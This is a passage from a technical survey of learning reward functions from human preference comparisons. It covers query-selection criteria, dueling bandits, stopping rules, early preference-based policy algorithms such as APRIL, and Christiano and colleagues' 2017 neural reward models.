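*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses the criterion to suggest steps that would help someone reverse an automated decision. It builds each set of options greedily, adding whichever option raises the score most. Choosing four options out of 1,000 this way takes about 4,000 evaluations instead of 41 billion. If people choose without error, the resulting set is guaranteed to score at least 63% as high as the best one. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses an approximation of the criterion to train policies.

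Another criterion, from Wilde, Kulić and Smith in 2020, looks for two plausible reward functions for which a mix-up would be costly. Let ξₐ be the best trajectory under reward function a and ξᵦ the best under b. The score is

P(a) · P(b) · [Rₐ(ξₐ) − Rₐ(ξᵦ) + Rᵦ(ξᵦ) − Rᵦ(ξₐ)],

and the system shows the person ξₐ and ξᵦ from the highest-scoring pair. The bracket adds up the reward lost by following b's plan when a is right, and the reverse. For speed weights of 2 and 4 the two plans are the same, so the score is zero. For the speed and smoothness hypotheses, if the only choices are the fast, jerky clip and the slow, smooth one, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 1.

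In their work on Gaussian processes, Bıyık and colleagues report that this method found the best trajectory with fewer queries than the leading method for learning the whole reward function. But this method has to find the best trajectory for every reward function it considers, so on many tasks, producing a single question requires running reinforcement learning repeatedly.

Ellis and colleagues avoid this planning by measuring whether the remaining reward functions are alike in the ways that matter. The designer's definition of similarity becomes a function f(w, w′), which is higher when two reward functions are more alike. The score of a query is

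Σ E[P(answer | w) · P(answer | w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(answer), summed over the answers,

where E averages over two independent draws, w and w′, from the posterior. This equals the similarity the system should expect between two such draws once it has heard the answer. With M samples there are M² pairs to compare, but the system can reuse their similarities for every candidate query.

The criterion is most useful when the robot will work somewhere other than where it learned. In one test, simulated respondents compared the movements of a robot arm feeding a patient, and the researchers evaluated the learned reward on a different model of arm. All three versions of the new criterion beat information gain on all three similarity measures. The simulated respondents were more consistent than many real people, with answers that matched the true reward about 95% of the time. To use the criterion, the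 designer must know enough about the new setting to supply typical trajectories from it.

### Limiting bad options while learning

The criteria so far treat a query as a way to learn and ignore what the person goes through to answer it. That is acceptable for short clips, but someone who compares two settings of a powered exoskeleton has to walk in both. In a dueling bandit, the learner pays for every poor option it shows. The usual measure of this cost is regret (different from the regret model of how people judge clips):

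regret per query = ½ [P(best beats A) − ½] + ½ [P(best beats B) − ½].

If the best option would beat A 60% of the time and B 80% of the time, showing A and B incurs a regret of 0.2, the average of its margins over 50%. Regret falls to zero only when both options shown are the best one, so a successful learner ends up comparing the best option with itself. That query has zero information gain because the answer teaches the system nothing. Minimizing regret and maximizing information gain therefore lead to opposite behaviour once learning is nearly complete.

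Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced a method of this kind for search engines in 2009. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods and see which method's results attract more clicks, but every bad ranking wastes a user's time. Their algorithm tries a slight change to the current ranking method's settings in a random direction, compares the new version with the old, and moves the settings a small step in that direction if the new version wins. This takes almost no computation and needs no posterior, but it uses each comparison only once.

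Double Thompson sampling, which Huasen Wu and Xin Liu published in 2016, makes fuller use of past comparisons among a fixed set of options. For each pair, it keeps a probability distribution over how often one option beats the other. Each query takes two rounds of random draws:

1. The algorithm draws a winning probability for every pair and picks the option that beats the most others, leaving out options that past results have effectively ruled out.
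2. It draws new probabilities of beating that first option and picks the opponent with the highest one. It leaves out opponents that past results already show to be better than the first option, and the first option itself counts as an opponent with a probability of one half.

An option with few past comparisons has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high number for it and compares it again, which rarely happens for an option that has lost repeatedly. Once no rival's draw is above one half, the algorithm compares the leader with itself and regret stops accumulating. With 100 options, the first step needs 4,950 draws, which a computer can do almost instantly.

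Researchers have used a related form of Thompson sampling to find comfortable exoskeleton gaits. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that it chose queries very quickly but needed more of them than their Gaussian-process methods did. It is a poor choice when each answer takes a long time to get and a bad option is harmless, but a better one when the person has to experience every option while the system learns.

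### Where candidate queries come from

A criterion can only rank the queries that the system considers. The simplest source of queries is a pool of trajectories generated in advance. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 queries from random actions and searched among them. If the system uses 100 sampled reward functions, scoring the whole pool takes about 50 million predictions per question. Random actions also rarely produce skilled behaviour, so the pool may contain few of the comparisons that matter late in learning.

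Sadigh and colleagues instead had the system construct trajectories by optimising the selection criterion over the robot's actions. This can produce behaviour that no pool contains, but each question requires a new and difficult search, which is why participants in the study with the keyboard-controlled arm waited so long for each query.

*CRED* (2026) starts from the reward functions instead of the trajectories, and also changes the surroundings:

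1. The system draws many reward functions from the posterior and keeps a varied subset.
2. For each one, it plans the trajectory that would be best if that reward function were the true one.
3. It scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain.
4. It tries the same steps in other simulated environments and asks about the best pair it finds anywhere.

Changing the environment matters because comparisons in a single environment may not reveal a preference. If every short route to a customer is paved, comparing sensible routes won't show how the person feels about driving over grass. *CRED* can change the surface of the streets in simulation, move the objects on a table, or alter the wind for a lunar lander. It uses a Gaussian process to choose which environments to try, much as Brochu and colleagues did to choose images.

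With ten simulated users per task, the learned rewards reached an average correlation with the true ones of 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for street navigation. The lander passed 0.95 within four queries and the table within ten. A competing method that showed variations on its current best behaviour levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the varied reward functions or the redesigned environments made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was usually worse than searching for informative ones, although on navigation, random movements in random environments did no worse.

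In the user study, 25 people recruited on a university campus answered six queries per task with each method. On navigation, *CRED* reached a median correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for random movements in random environments and 0.38 for variations on the current best behaviour. Its advantage over random movements was statistically significant on navigation but not on the tabletop task, where the medians were still far apart. Participants also rated its questions easier to answer (6 out of 7, against 4.5 and 5). The instructions told participants what to prefer, so the study shows only that people could convey a given goal in six answers, which may be easier than working out their own priorities.

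### When only a trial reveals the outcome

All these methods assume that the system can predict what it will show. A designer can choose an exoskeleton's settings, but can't know how tiring they will be for a particular person until that person walks in the exoskeleton. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) have the system learn two models at once. One predicts the physical outcomes of each setting, and the other predicts how much the person values those outcomes. The person tries one new setting at a time and compares it with the previous one, so each trial produces one label.

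Information gain can go wrong here because the system might choose a setting for an outcome that then fails to occur. Park and Collins propose a criterion called Boundary Lookahead. The system first picks a set Z of settings whose comparison with the current one is still uncertain, which places them near the boundary between better and worse. It then scores each candidate trial τ by how much the trial should reduce that uncertainty:

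score(τ) = U(Z now) − E[U(Z after trying τ)],

where U is the average information gain still available from comparisons with the settings in Z. A trial can score well because the label reveals something about the person's values, because the measured outcome improves the physical predictions, or both. The cost is high, since the system has to imagine the possible results of each candidate trial and update both models for each result. Park and Collins therefore calculate the score approximately and only for a shortlist.

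A test on 30 simulated users, with eight outcomes each, compared three ways of choosing queries. To predict preferences with 10% error, the system needed 958 queries with random selection, 563 with information gain and 413 with Boundary Lookahead. At an assumed two minutes per query, Boundary Lookahead would save about 18 hours over random selection. On pairs that differed by at least a moderate amount, it reached the same error after about 50 queries.

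Information gain did worse as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes it needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it favored regions where the sampled reward functions differed only because there was little data to constrain them. The two active methods were about equally good at finding the best setting overall. Boundary Lookahead was better when the system had to choose again under 210 different restrictions on the settings, as it might for a new device.

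No real person has yet taught an exoskeleton this way. Even 413 trials would take nearly 14 hours of walking, and tired people may answer less consistently than the simulation assumed. Leaving out an outcome that people cared about raised the error sharply, while including irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm.

### Asking several questions at once

When the system chooses one question at a time, the respondent has to wait after each answer while it updates its estimate and searches for the next question. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) had the system choose several questions together. This shortens the wait per question, but the system can't use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later questions, so it generally needs to ask more questions.

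Simply taking the highest-scoring queries works badly because they tend to be nearly identical. In the speed-or-smoothness example, the first query is worth 0.47 bits. Asking it again is worth only 0.21 bits, even if the person's errors are independent, because the first answer has already resolved much of the uncertainty. A different question that initially scored 0.3 bits could easily be a better second choice.

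Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2022), in *APReL*, a software library for active preference learning, describe several ways to make a batch more varied. All of them start by discarding queries with low scores:

- Clustering groups similar queries together and takes the most central one from each group. A variant considers only queries at the outer edge of the set, which spreads the batch further.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar queries, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is the right size.
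- A determinantal point process gives a probability to each possible batch, which is higher when the queries are both informative and different from each other. The system looks for the most probable batch.

Among the simpler methods, successive elimination often needs the fewest answers. The shortcut formula from the Stanford slides can also vary the queries in a batch without a separate step. The system adds one query to the batch and updates its uncertainty Σ as if the person had answered it. Similar queries then score lower, while queries about other features keep most of their score.

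### When to stop asking

A fixed number of questions is easy to plan but ignores what the answers have revealed. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of each query, and the system stops when even the best query has a negative result:

stop if I(Q) − c(Q) < 0 for every query Q.

The cost can represent the time a question takes or how hard it is to interpret. In simulations where the cost was lower for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, the rule stopped asking questions close to the best moment. The designer has to express the cost in bits, which means deciding how many bits of information about a person's reward function a minute of their time is worth.

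Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this rule is optimal. Several answers together can't give more information about the reward than the sum of what each would give alone, so if no single question would give enough information to justify asking it, no list of questions would either. This argument is sound for a list fixed in advance, but a system that chooses each question after receiving the last answer can sometimes do better.

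For example, suppose a car's passengers are equally likely to be commuters or tourists. Commuters are evenly split on how fast to merge, and tourists on whether to take the coastal road, but each group would answer the other's question at random. Either question yields 0.5 bits. A third question, which identifies the group with 89% reliability, also yields 0.5 bits. If every question costs 0.6 bits, a system following the rule asks nothing. But asking about the group first and then asking the matching question yields 0.5 + 0.89 = 1.39 bits for a cost of 1.2.

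In Boutilier's ring of six outcomes, no single answer could change the decision but two could, so the value of information has the same weakness. Bıyık acknowledges in a later thesis that greedily maximizing information gain is not guaranteed in general to come close to the best adaptive strategy. One precaution is to require a minimum number of questions before the stopping rule takes effect, or to check pairs of questions before stopping.

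The stopping rule should also match the purpose of the questions. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final recommendation, to decide when to stop. The designer can weigh that improvement directly against the effort of answering. For the person whose weight on speed is either 2 or 4, this rule ends the questions at once, because the robot would take the fastest route either way. A rule based on information gain could continue the questions if they took little enough effort to answer.

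## Training a policy from a few dozen answers: the first algorithms

Well-chosen questions reduce the number of answers a system needs, but it still has to turn those answers into a policy. Between 2011 and 2014, a few research groups built algorithms that handled the whole process, from the first comparison to a working controller. The algorithms differed in what they learned from an answer: which action is better in a particular state, how good a whole behaviour is, or which policy the respondent has in mind.

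### Ranking the actions in each state

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) adapted an older method that improves a policy in rounds. The older method uses a simulator to try every action in a sample of states, then trains a classifier to pick the best action. A state provides a training example only if one action clearly beats all the others. If two actions are equally good and two are bad, the method learns nothing from that state, even though the simulation showed that each good action beats each bad one.

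Cheng and colleagues kept those comparisons. A round of their algorithm goes like this:

1. The system takes a sample of states. In each state it tries every action in simulation, following its current policy afterwards. It repeats each of these simulated runs, or rollouts, many times.
2. It compares the results for each pair of actions with a statistical test. If one action did significantly better, the system records a preference for it in that state.
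3. It trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions to predict, from the state, which of the two is better. Five actions need ten classifiers.
4. In any state, including ones it has never sampled, the classifiers vote and the new policy takes the action with the most support. The system then starts the next round.

The policy needs only the order of the actions, so the system never has to learn how much better one action is than another. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, a longer account of the same work, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) measured how many sampled states gave the system something to learn from. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

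| Actions available | Pole: usable states, older method | Pole: usable states, with preferences | Car: usable states, older method | Car: usable states, with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 32% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 76% | 23% | 51% |
| 9 | 27% | 78% | 15% | 54% |

With more actions to choose from, it is rarer for one action to be clearly the best, but some pairs of actions still differ clearly. As the number of actions grew, the older method's best success rate fell, while the preference-based method's stayed about the same.

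The simulator, rather than a person, supplied the preferences in these experiments, and on these two tasks it derived them from an ordinary numerical reward. There would have been too many for a person to supply, since 50 states with five actions each can produce 500 preferences in a single round. A variant that compared only two random actions per state, but visited more states, learned about as much from each preference. It needed more simulated steps, which would matter less if a person were supplying the preferences.

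Fürnkranz and colleagues had human judgments in mind, such as the symbols chess commentators use to mark moves, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. These symbols rank moves without showing how much better one is than another. But the algorithm needs fresh comparisons for each new policy, and the commentary covers only games that people have already played.

The researchers' second experiment used preferences for a goal that is hard to express as a number. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the system chooses a monthly dose for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. An earlier team had trained a policy for this simulation with a numerical reward, which required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death. Cheng and colleagues used three rules instead:

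- A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that the patient does not.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is better if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them.
- Otherwise the system records no preference.

Fürnkranz and colleagues trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. No random mixture of fixed doses could beat it on both toxicity and tumour size. They also report a significantly lower death rate than with any of four fixed doses or with random dosing. The rules don't specify how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, so the policy's balance between the two comes from the simulation and the learning method, and a patient might want a different balance.

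### Scoring whole behaviours

Also in 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, set out to train robots without a simulator. They were interested in swarms of small, cheap robots. Simulating a swarm is slow, and inaccurate because no two robots are quite alike. A person can't easily demonstrate the task either, since the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody knows what each robot should do. In their method, a person watches each attempt and ranks it against earlier ones.

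Their robots run on neural networks, whose weights the system can adjust. Learning a person's preferences directly as a function of those weights would be hard, because a tiny change might make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and completely alter the rest of its journey. The researchers therefore described each policy both by its weights and by the behaviour it produces.

To describe behaviour, the robot records its sensor and motor readings at every step. If a reading is more than a set distance from all those stored so far, it becomes a new "sensorimotor state". The description of a trajectory is the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. Nobody has to design these features, but they can include only what the robot senses. If a person objects to a noise that the robot can't hear, the system can't directly represent the complaint.

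The system scores a behaviour u with a weighted sum, U(u) = Σ wᵢuᵢ. After each answer it finds the weights again by solving a ranking problem:

minimise ½ Σ wᵢ² + C Σ ξⱼ, where U(better) − U(worse) ≥ 1 − ξⱼ and ξⱼ ≥ 0 for every answer j.

The solution is the smallest set of weights that scores the better behaviour in each pair at least 1 higher than the other. If the answers conflict, some of these gaps can fall short by ξⱼ, with a penalty set by C.

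Suppose a robot has three sensorimotor states: touching a wall, crossing open floor and being near a target. Behaviour A divides its time between them as (0.6, 0.4, 0) and behaviour B as (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). If the person prefers B, the solution is w = (−1.67, 0.83, 0.83). The system has learned to avoid walls, but it gives open floor and the target equal weight, because B spends 0.2 more of its time in each than A does.

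A sensorimotor state that the robot has never visited has a weight of zero, so this score gives the robot no reason to look for new ones. The 2011 algorithm therefore added a bonus for behaviour that differed from earlier attempts. APRIL, published the following year, replaced the bonus with an approximation of Viappiani and Boutilier's expected utility of selection. Computing the exact version means averaging over every set of weights that fits the answers so far, which is impractical with many features. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues instead considered what each possible answer would teach the system:

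1. The system runs a candidate policy and records its behaviour u. The best behaviour so far is b.
2. It adds "u is better than b" to the real answers and solves the ranking problem. This gives a score U⁺ and a minimum cost F⁺.
3. It adds "b is better than u" instead and solves the problem again, which gives U⁻ and F⁻.
4. It combines the results: AEUS(u) = U⁺(u) / F⁺ + U⁻(b) / F⁻.

The factor 1/F roughly measures how likely each answer is. An answer that fits badly with the earlier ones requires large weights, which raise F and reduce that answer's influence.

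In the three-state example, B is the best behaviour so far. Suppose the system is considering C, which spends most of its time near the target, and D, which spends half its time against the wall.

| Candidate | 1/F⁺ | U⁺ of the candidate | 1/F⁻ | U⁻ of B | AEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| D (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.03 | −1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

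The person has already rejected a behaviour with a lot of wall contact, so they are unlikely to prefer D, and that possibility adds little to the case for showing it. The system would therefore show C. The person's answer would also help it determine whether they care about the target or only about staying off the wall.

The system can't work backwards from a promising behaviour to the weights that would produce it, so it has to try different weights and record the resulting behaviour. It can run many candidates for every one the person sees, which saves the person time but uses more robot time.

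Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on mountain car and on a modified version of the cancer simulation, with policies of 37 and 397 weights. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory. That method found the best policy in its second round on the cancer task and after an average of seven rounds on mountain car. APRIL caught up on both tasks after about 15 demonstrations of its own. Each of these led to one comparison with the best behaviour so far, so about 15 bits of feedback replaced an expert's demonstration.

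A program supplied those answers using a fixed rule for each task. On mountain car, it preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. A person would have had to judge runs of up to 1,000 steps. On the cancer task, it preferred the treatment with the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity. That sum sets a fixed trade-off between the two, of the kind Cheng and colleagues had avoided.

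The experiments also don't show how much APRIL gained from choosing its questions, because neither task included a version that chose them at random. Akrour and colleagues did make that comparison on an artificial problem, where the system had to find the best of 1,000 points. Their criterion worked well, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions grew from 10 to 100.

### Inferring the policy a person has in mind

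*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) shortened what the respondent has to watch. A trajectory preference query shows two short trajectories that start from the same state, and the respondent says which is more like the behaviour they want. The system tries to work out the policy behind the answers without learning a reward function.

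To do this, it needs a measure of how much two trajectories differ. Wilson and colleagues added up the distances between them at each step:

f(ξ, ξ′) = Σ ( ‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖ ), over all the steps,

where s and a are the state and action in one trajectory and s′ and a′ are those in the other. If θ stands for the parameters of a possible target policy, d(ξ, θ) is the average difference between ξ and the trajectories this policy would produce from the same start. The chance that the respondent prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ then follows a probit model:

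P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = Φ( (d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ ).

With σ = 1, a trajectory closer to the target by 1 wins 84% of the time, and one closer by 2 wins 98% of the time.

This model treats similarity to the target policy as quality, which isn't always right. If the target policy passes an obstacle on the left, an equally good route on the right counts as a large error. A weighted sum of suitable features could give both routes the same score.

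The system starts with a normal distribution over the policy's parameters and updates it with each answer. It can't calculate the posterior exactly, so it samples policies from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to move towards more probable policies. Calculating that slope means simulating trajectories from each policy it considers, so the method needs a good simulator. At the end, the system picks the most probable policy in its sample.

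Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways to choose queries. One, query by disagreement, is a version of query by committee that looks for two clearly different trajectories. It draws a start state at random, draws two policies from the posterior, and simulates a short run of each. If the runs differ by more than a threshold, it shows them to the respondent. Otherwise it tries another start state and pair of policies. If no pair of runs passes the threshold after a set number of tries, it shows the pair that differed most.

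Expected belief change generates many candidate queries in the same way and picks the one whose answer should shift the posterior most:

EBC(Q) = Σ P(answer) · ∫ | P(θ | answer) − P(θ) | dθ, summed over both answers.

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, speed and smoothness, asking about a fast clip and a smooth one moves the probability of each hypothesis from 0.5 by 0.381, whatever the answer. This query scores 0.76, and a query with two identical clips scores zero. In the experiments, this criterion did slightly better than query by disagreement on all but one task, but took about ten times as much computation.

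### Why choosing queries helped on some tasks and not others

Wilson and colleagues tested both criteria against random queries on four control tasks. On mountain car, the system needed more than 500 random queries to match what it learned from 50 chosen by expected belief change. Choosing queries also helped greatly with balancing a pole on a cart, but it helped only slightly with balancing a bicycle and with swinging a two-link robot called an acrobot into a handstand.

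In the mountain car and pole tasks, large regions of the policy space produce almost the same behaviour. Two policies drawn at random often came from the same region, so the respondent had trouble telling their trajectories apart, and later queries tended to repeat earlier ones. The active methods avoided this by looking for queries whose answers would be informative.

On the acrobot task, 25 random queries were enough to find the target policy, which left little room for improvement. On the bicycle task, the researchers had already made the queries easier to answer by starting each one close to balance and running each trajectory for 300 steps instead of about ten. From most positions a bicycle falls whatever the rider does, so trajectories that start there reveal little about the policy. With the new setup, poor policies were easy to spot and better ones were not rare. Random queries therefore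 worked well, and the choice of start states removed much of the need for a selection criterion.

The tenfold saving on mountain car may also be partly due to the choice of baseline. The random method drew its policies from the starting distribution, regardless of the answers so far, while the active methods drew theirs from the posterior. A fairer test of the criteria would have included random pairs drawn from the posterior, since those pairs would also improve as the system learned.

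As with APRIL, a program gave the answers. It generated them from a hand-designed target policy, using the same probit formula that the learning algorithm used to model responses. Real respondents may not measure similarity by adding up distances, and they may have only a vague idea of the policy they want.

Both criteria also try to learn the whole policy, including details that may not affect the task. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) considers a robot that can ask only one question before it must act. The method first uses the expected utility of selection to find the set of complete policies that would be most useful to ask about. Complete policies are hard to compare, so it then looks for short trajectories whose comparison best predicts which policy the person would have chosen. This sometimes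 produced better questions than earlier techniques, particularly when the person had only a few trajectories to compare. But Zhang and colleagues assumed that the person never errs and that the true reward function is on a known list.

### How much to trust the respondent

Respondents are likely to have trouble comparing behaviours early in training, when all of them may look equally bad, and near the end, when all of them look good and are easy to rank wrongly. In *Interactive Robot Education*, the team behind APRIL had already begun to allow for mistakes and loss of interest. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) went further by having the system treat the respondent's competence as uncertain.

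In their model, a person always picks the better behaviour if the difference in value, z, is larger than some threshold δ. Below that threshold, the chance of picking the better one falls steadily towards one half as the difference shrinks. The system doesn't know δ, so it averages over every value from 0 to a maximum M:

P(y over y′) = ½ + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / |z|)), for differences no larger than M.

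With M = 1, the person has a 67% chance of choosing the better behaviour when the difference is 0.1, and a 92% chance when it is 0.5. The designer sets M, and a higher value means less trust in the person's answers. But under this model the person never errs when the difference is larger than M, so if M is too low, one careless answer to an easy question could eliminate the person's true preferences.

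Trusting respondents too little also caused problems. On a small grid task with simulated respondents, Akrour and colleagues found that respondents went on to make more mistakes when the system underestimated their competence. Underestimating competence makes the system learn more slowly from each answer, so it keeps showing less relevant behaviours. The respondent is more likely to misjudge these, which gives the system worse answers to learn from. The tests covered accurate estimates and underestimates of competence, but not overestimates.

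The system needed an average of two queries to learn to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to balance a bicycle. Two answers can distinguish at most four possibilities, so they can't have specified much of the pole-balancing policy. Most of it must have come from the system's own search and from its description of behaviour, which had only nine features, including one centred on the balanced position.

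Akrour and colleagues compared their 15 bicycle queries with about 20 in Wilson and colleagues' work, and attributed the improvement to a more compact search space. But their demonstrations could last up to 30,000 steps, a hundred times as long as Wilson and colleagues' trajectories. To save effort, the respondent watched only one new behaviour per query and compared it with their memory of the best one so far, but 15 of these answers could still take much longer than 20 of Wilson and colleagues'. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that APRIL's long demonstrations made errors more likely, while Wilson and colleagues' short ones depended on knowing which start states were worth asking about.

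Active reward learning, which Christian Daniel and colleagues published in 2014, uses ratings instead of comparisons. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that a person can give each trajectory a numerical rating. Ratings imply a ranking, so a preference algorithm could use the same data, but it would discard how far apart the ratings are. Wirth and colleagues also describe a 2015 system that accepted both ratings and comparisons and seemed to do better with a mixture, but they say this needs more testing with people.

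### How good the final policy will be

APRIL's approximation lacks the guarantees of the exact expected utility of selection. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide a guarantee for a different algorithm, which learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. They measure success by simple regret, the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one the system finally chooses. Unlike regret in a dueling bandit, simple regret doesn't count the poor options the respondent sees along the way.

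The system starts with a set of comparisons that someone has already made. It uses them to form a posterior over the reward function and another over how actions change the world, so it doesn't need an accurate simulator. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system draws a reward function and a model of the world from the posteriors, then draws a second pair independently.
2. It works out the best policy for each pair.
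3. It runs both policies and asks which trajectory is better.
4. It updates both posteriors.

After the last round, the algorithm chooses the best policy for the most probable reward function and model of the world. As in query by disagreement, the respondent compares the trajectories the system would follow under two plausible hypotheses. But the trajectories don't have to differ by a minimum amount, so some queries may be hard to answer.

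With S states, A actions, H steps per trajectory and K new comparisons, Agnihotri and colleagues proved that simple regret is, with high probability, at most on the order of

√(S²AH³ / K), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping it the same when the task is twice as long takes eight times as many. In a tiny world with six states, two actions and ten steps, S²AH³ is 72,000. If we ignore the constants and any help from the earlier comparisons, it would take about 72,000 new ones to guarantee a policy within one point of the best, when the maximum score is ten. The formula therefore shows how the number of comparisons needed grows with the task, but not how many a designer should plan for.

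The guarantee improves with more earlier comparisons and with a more competent respondent. Competence in this model covers both how consistently respondents follow their own idea of the reward and how close that idea is to the true reward. In simulations on mountain car and a small navigation task called RiverSwim, improving either one substantially reduced regret. The practical version of the algorithm needs both values as inputs, although Agnihotri and colleagues also give a way to estimate them.

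The algorithm had lower regret than two earlier ones on both tasks. However, it started with 1,000 previously collected comparisons, which one of the earlier algorithms could not use, so the test against that algorithm was uneven. A designer with only a few dozen answers in total would start with much less data.

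## Training neural networks against a learned reward

The algorithms of 2011 to 2014 could learn from a few dozen answers partly because their designers supplied a short list of features or a policy with few parameters. Nobody has such a list for a video game when the system's only input is pixels. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system used neural networks, which learn their own features, for both the policy and the reward model.

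### Acting, asking and fitting

The system goes through the same cycle as in the backflip example, but all the steps run at the same time. The policy learns in a simulator while a person compares clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

Because the reward model keeps changing, behaviour that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, so outdated rewards did not accumulate.

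The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the labels. Their outputs tend to be similar for clips like those the person has judged and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The system puts the outputs on a common scale and averages them to get the reward.

To fit the networks, the system uses the Bradley-Terry model with an allowance for careless answers. Under the plain model, one slip on an easy question can distort the reward a great deal. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability of an answer, the adjusted probability is

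P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05.

When one clip leads by 5, this raises the predicted chance of the wrong answer from 0.7% to 5.6%. The loss from a wrong answer falls from 5.0 to 2.9, so that answer has less influence on training.

Comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant or scale, but reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to both. The system therefore shifts the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation.

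The method draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, then selects queries from them using query by committee, with the three networks as the committee. It queries most often at the start. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels were for pairs of clips from an untrained policy, and the query rate then fell to half its initial level after two million steps.

The researchers also removed clues that could have revealed the goal. Many simulators end an attempt when the robot falls over, from which a learner can infer that falling matters, so the researchers removed these endings. In the video games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

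### Old methods on a new scale

Most of these ideas came from earlier work. APRIL had already fitted a reward function to comparisons and optimised a policy against it. Wilson and colleagues had asked for preferences between short clips, and Daniel and colleagues had chosen queries by the reward model's uncertainty.

The new part was the scale. Earlier systems had relied on hand-made features and controlled simple machines, and Wilson and colleagues had tested theirs only with simulated respondents. Christiano and colleagues used no hand-made features, trained robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and collected labels from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Using short clips made this practical. The researchers estimated that they gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as the APRIL team in less than ten times as much human time.

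### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested their system on eight simulated robot tasks, hiding the true reward function from it and using that function only to grade the result. With 700 labels from a simulated respondent, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and with 1,400 it slightly outperformed it. One possible reason is that the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the robot gets useful feedback sooner. They also mention that the two versions may have differed in the scale of their rewards.

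Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that learned significantly better from human labels. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. These comparisons are rough because each result with human labels comes from a single run, while each result with simulated labels is an average of five.

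The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beamrider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it learned more slowly but eventually got near that level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it never did. The researchers also collected 5,500 human labels per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the true reward. The game gives points for passing cars, which an untrained agent rarely does by accident, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

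The researchers used the same method to teach behaviours that had no reward function. Besides the backflip, they used 800 labels to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars. They supplied these labels themselves.

Five thousand Atari labels took about five hours of human work, which Christiano and colleagues estimated would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing cost about $25, so they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. That holds for tasks that anyone can judge in a few seconds, but labels cost much more when they require an expert.

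### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with one part of the system removed at a time, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

Collecting all the labels at the start caused the most striking failures, including the endless rallies in Pong. Single frames also worked much worse than clips, and the system would have needed many more labels to perform as well with them.

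According to *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), choosing queries by disagreement rather than at random gave better policies on some tasks, worse policies on others and no significant difference on the rest. Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty crude and suggested using the value of information instead.

The version with a single network is harder to interpret because disagreement between networks can't be measured with only one, so this version also had to use random queries. The fair comparison is with the ensemble that used random queries, because any difference between those two results comes from averaging three networks.

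### Demonstrations for a better start

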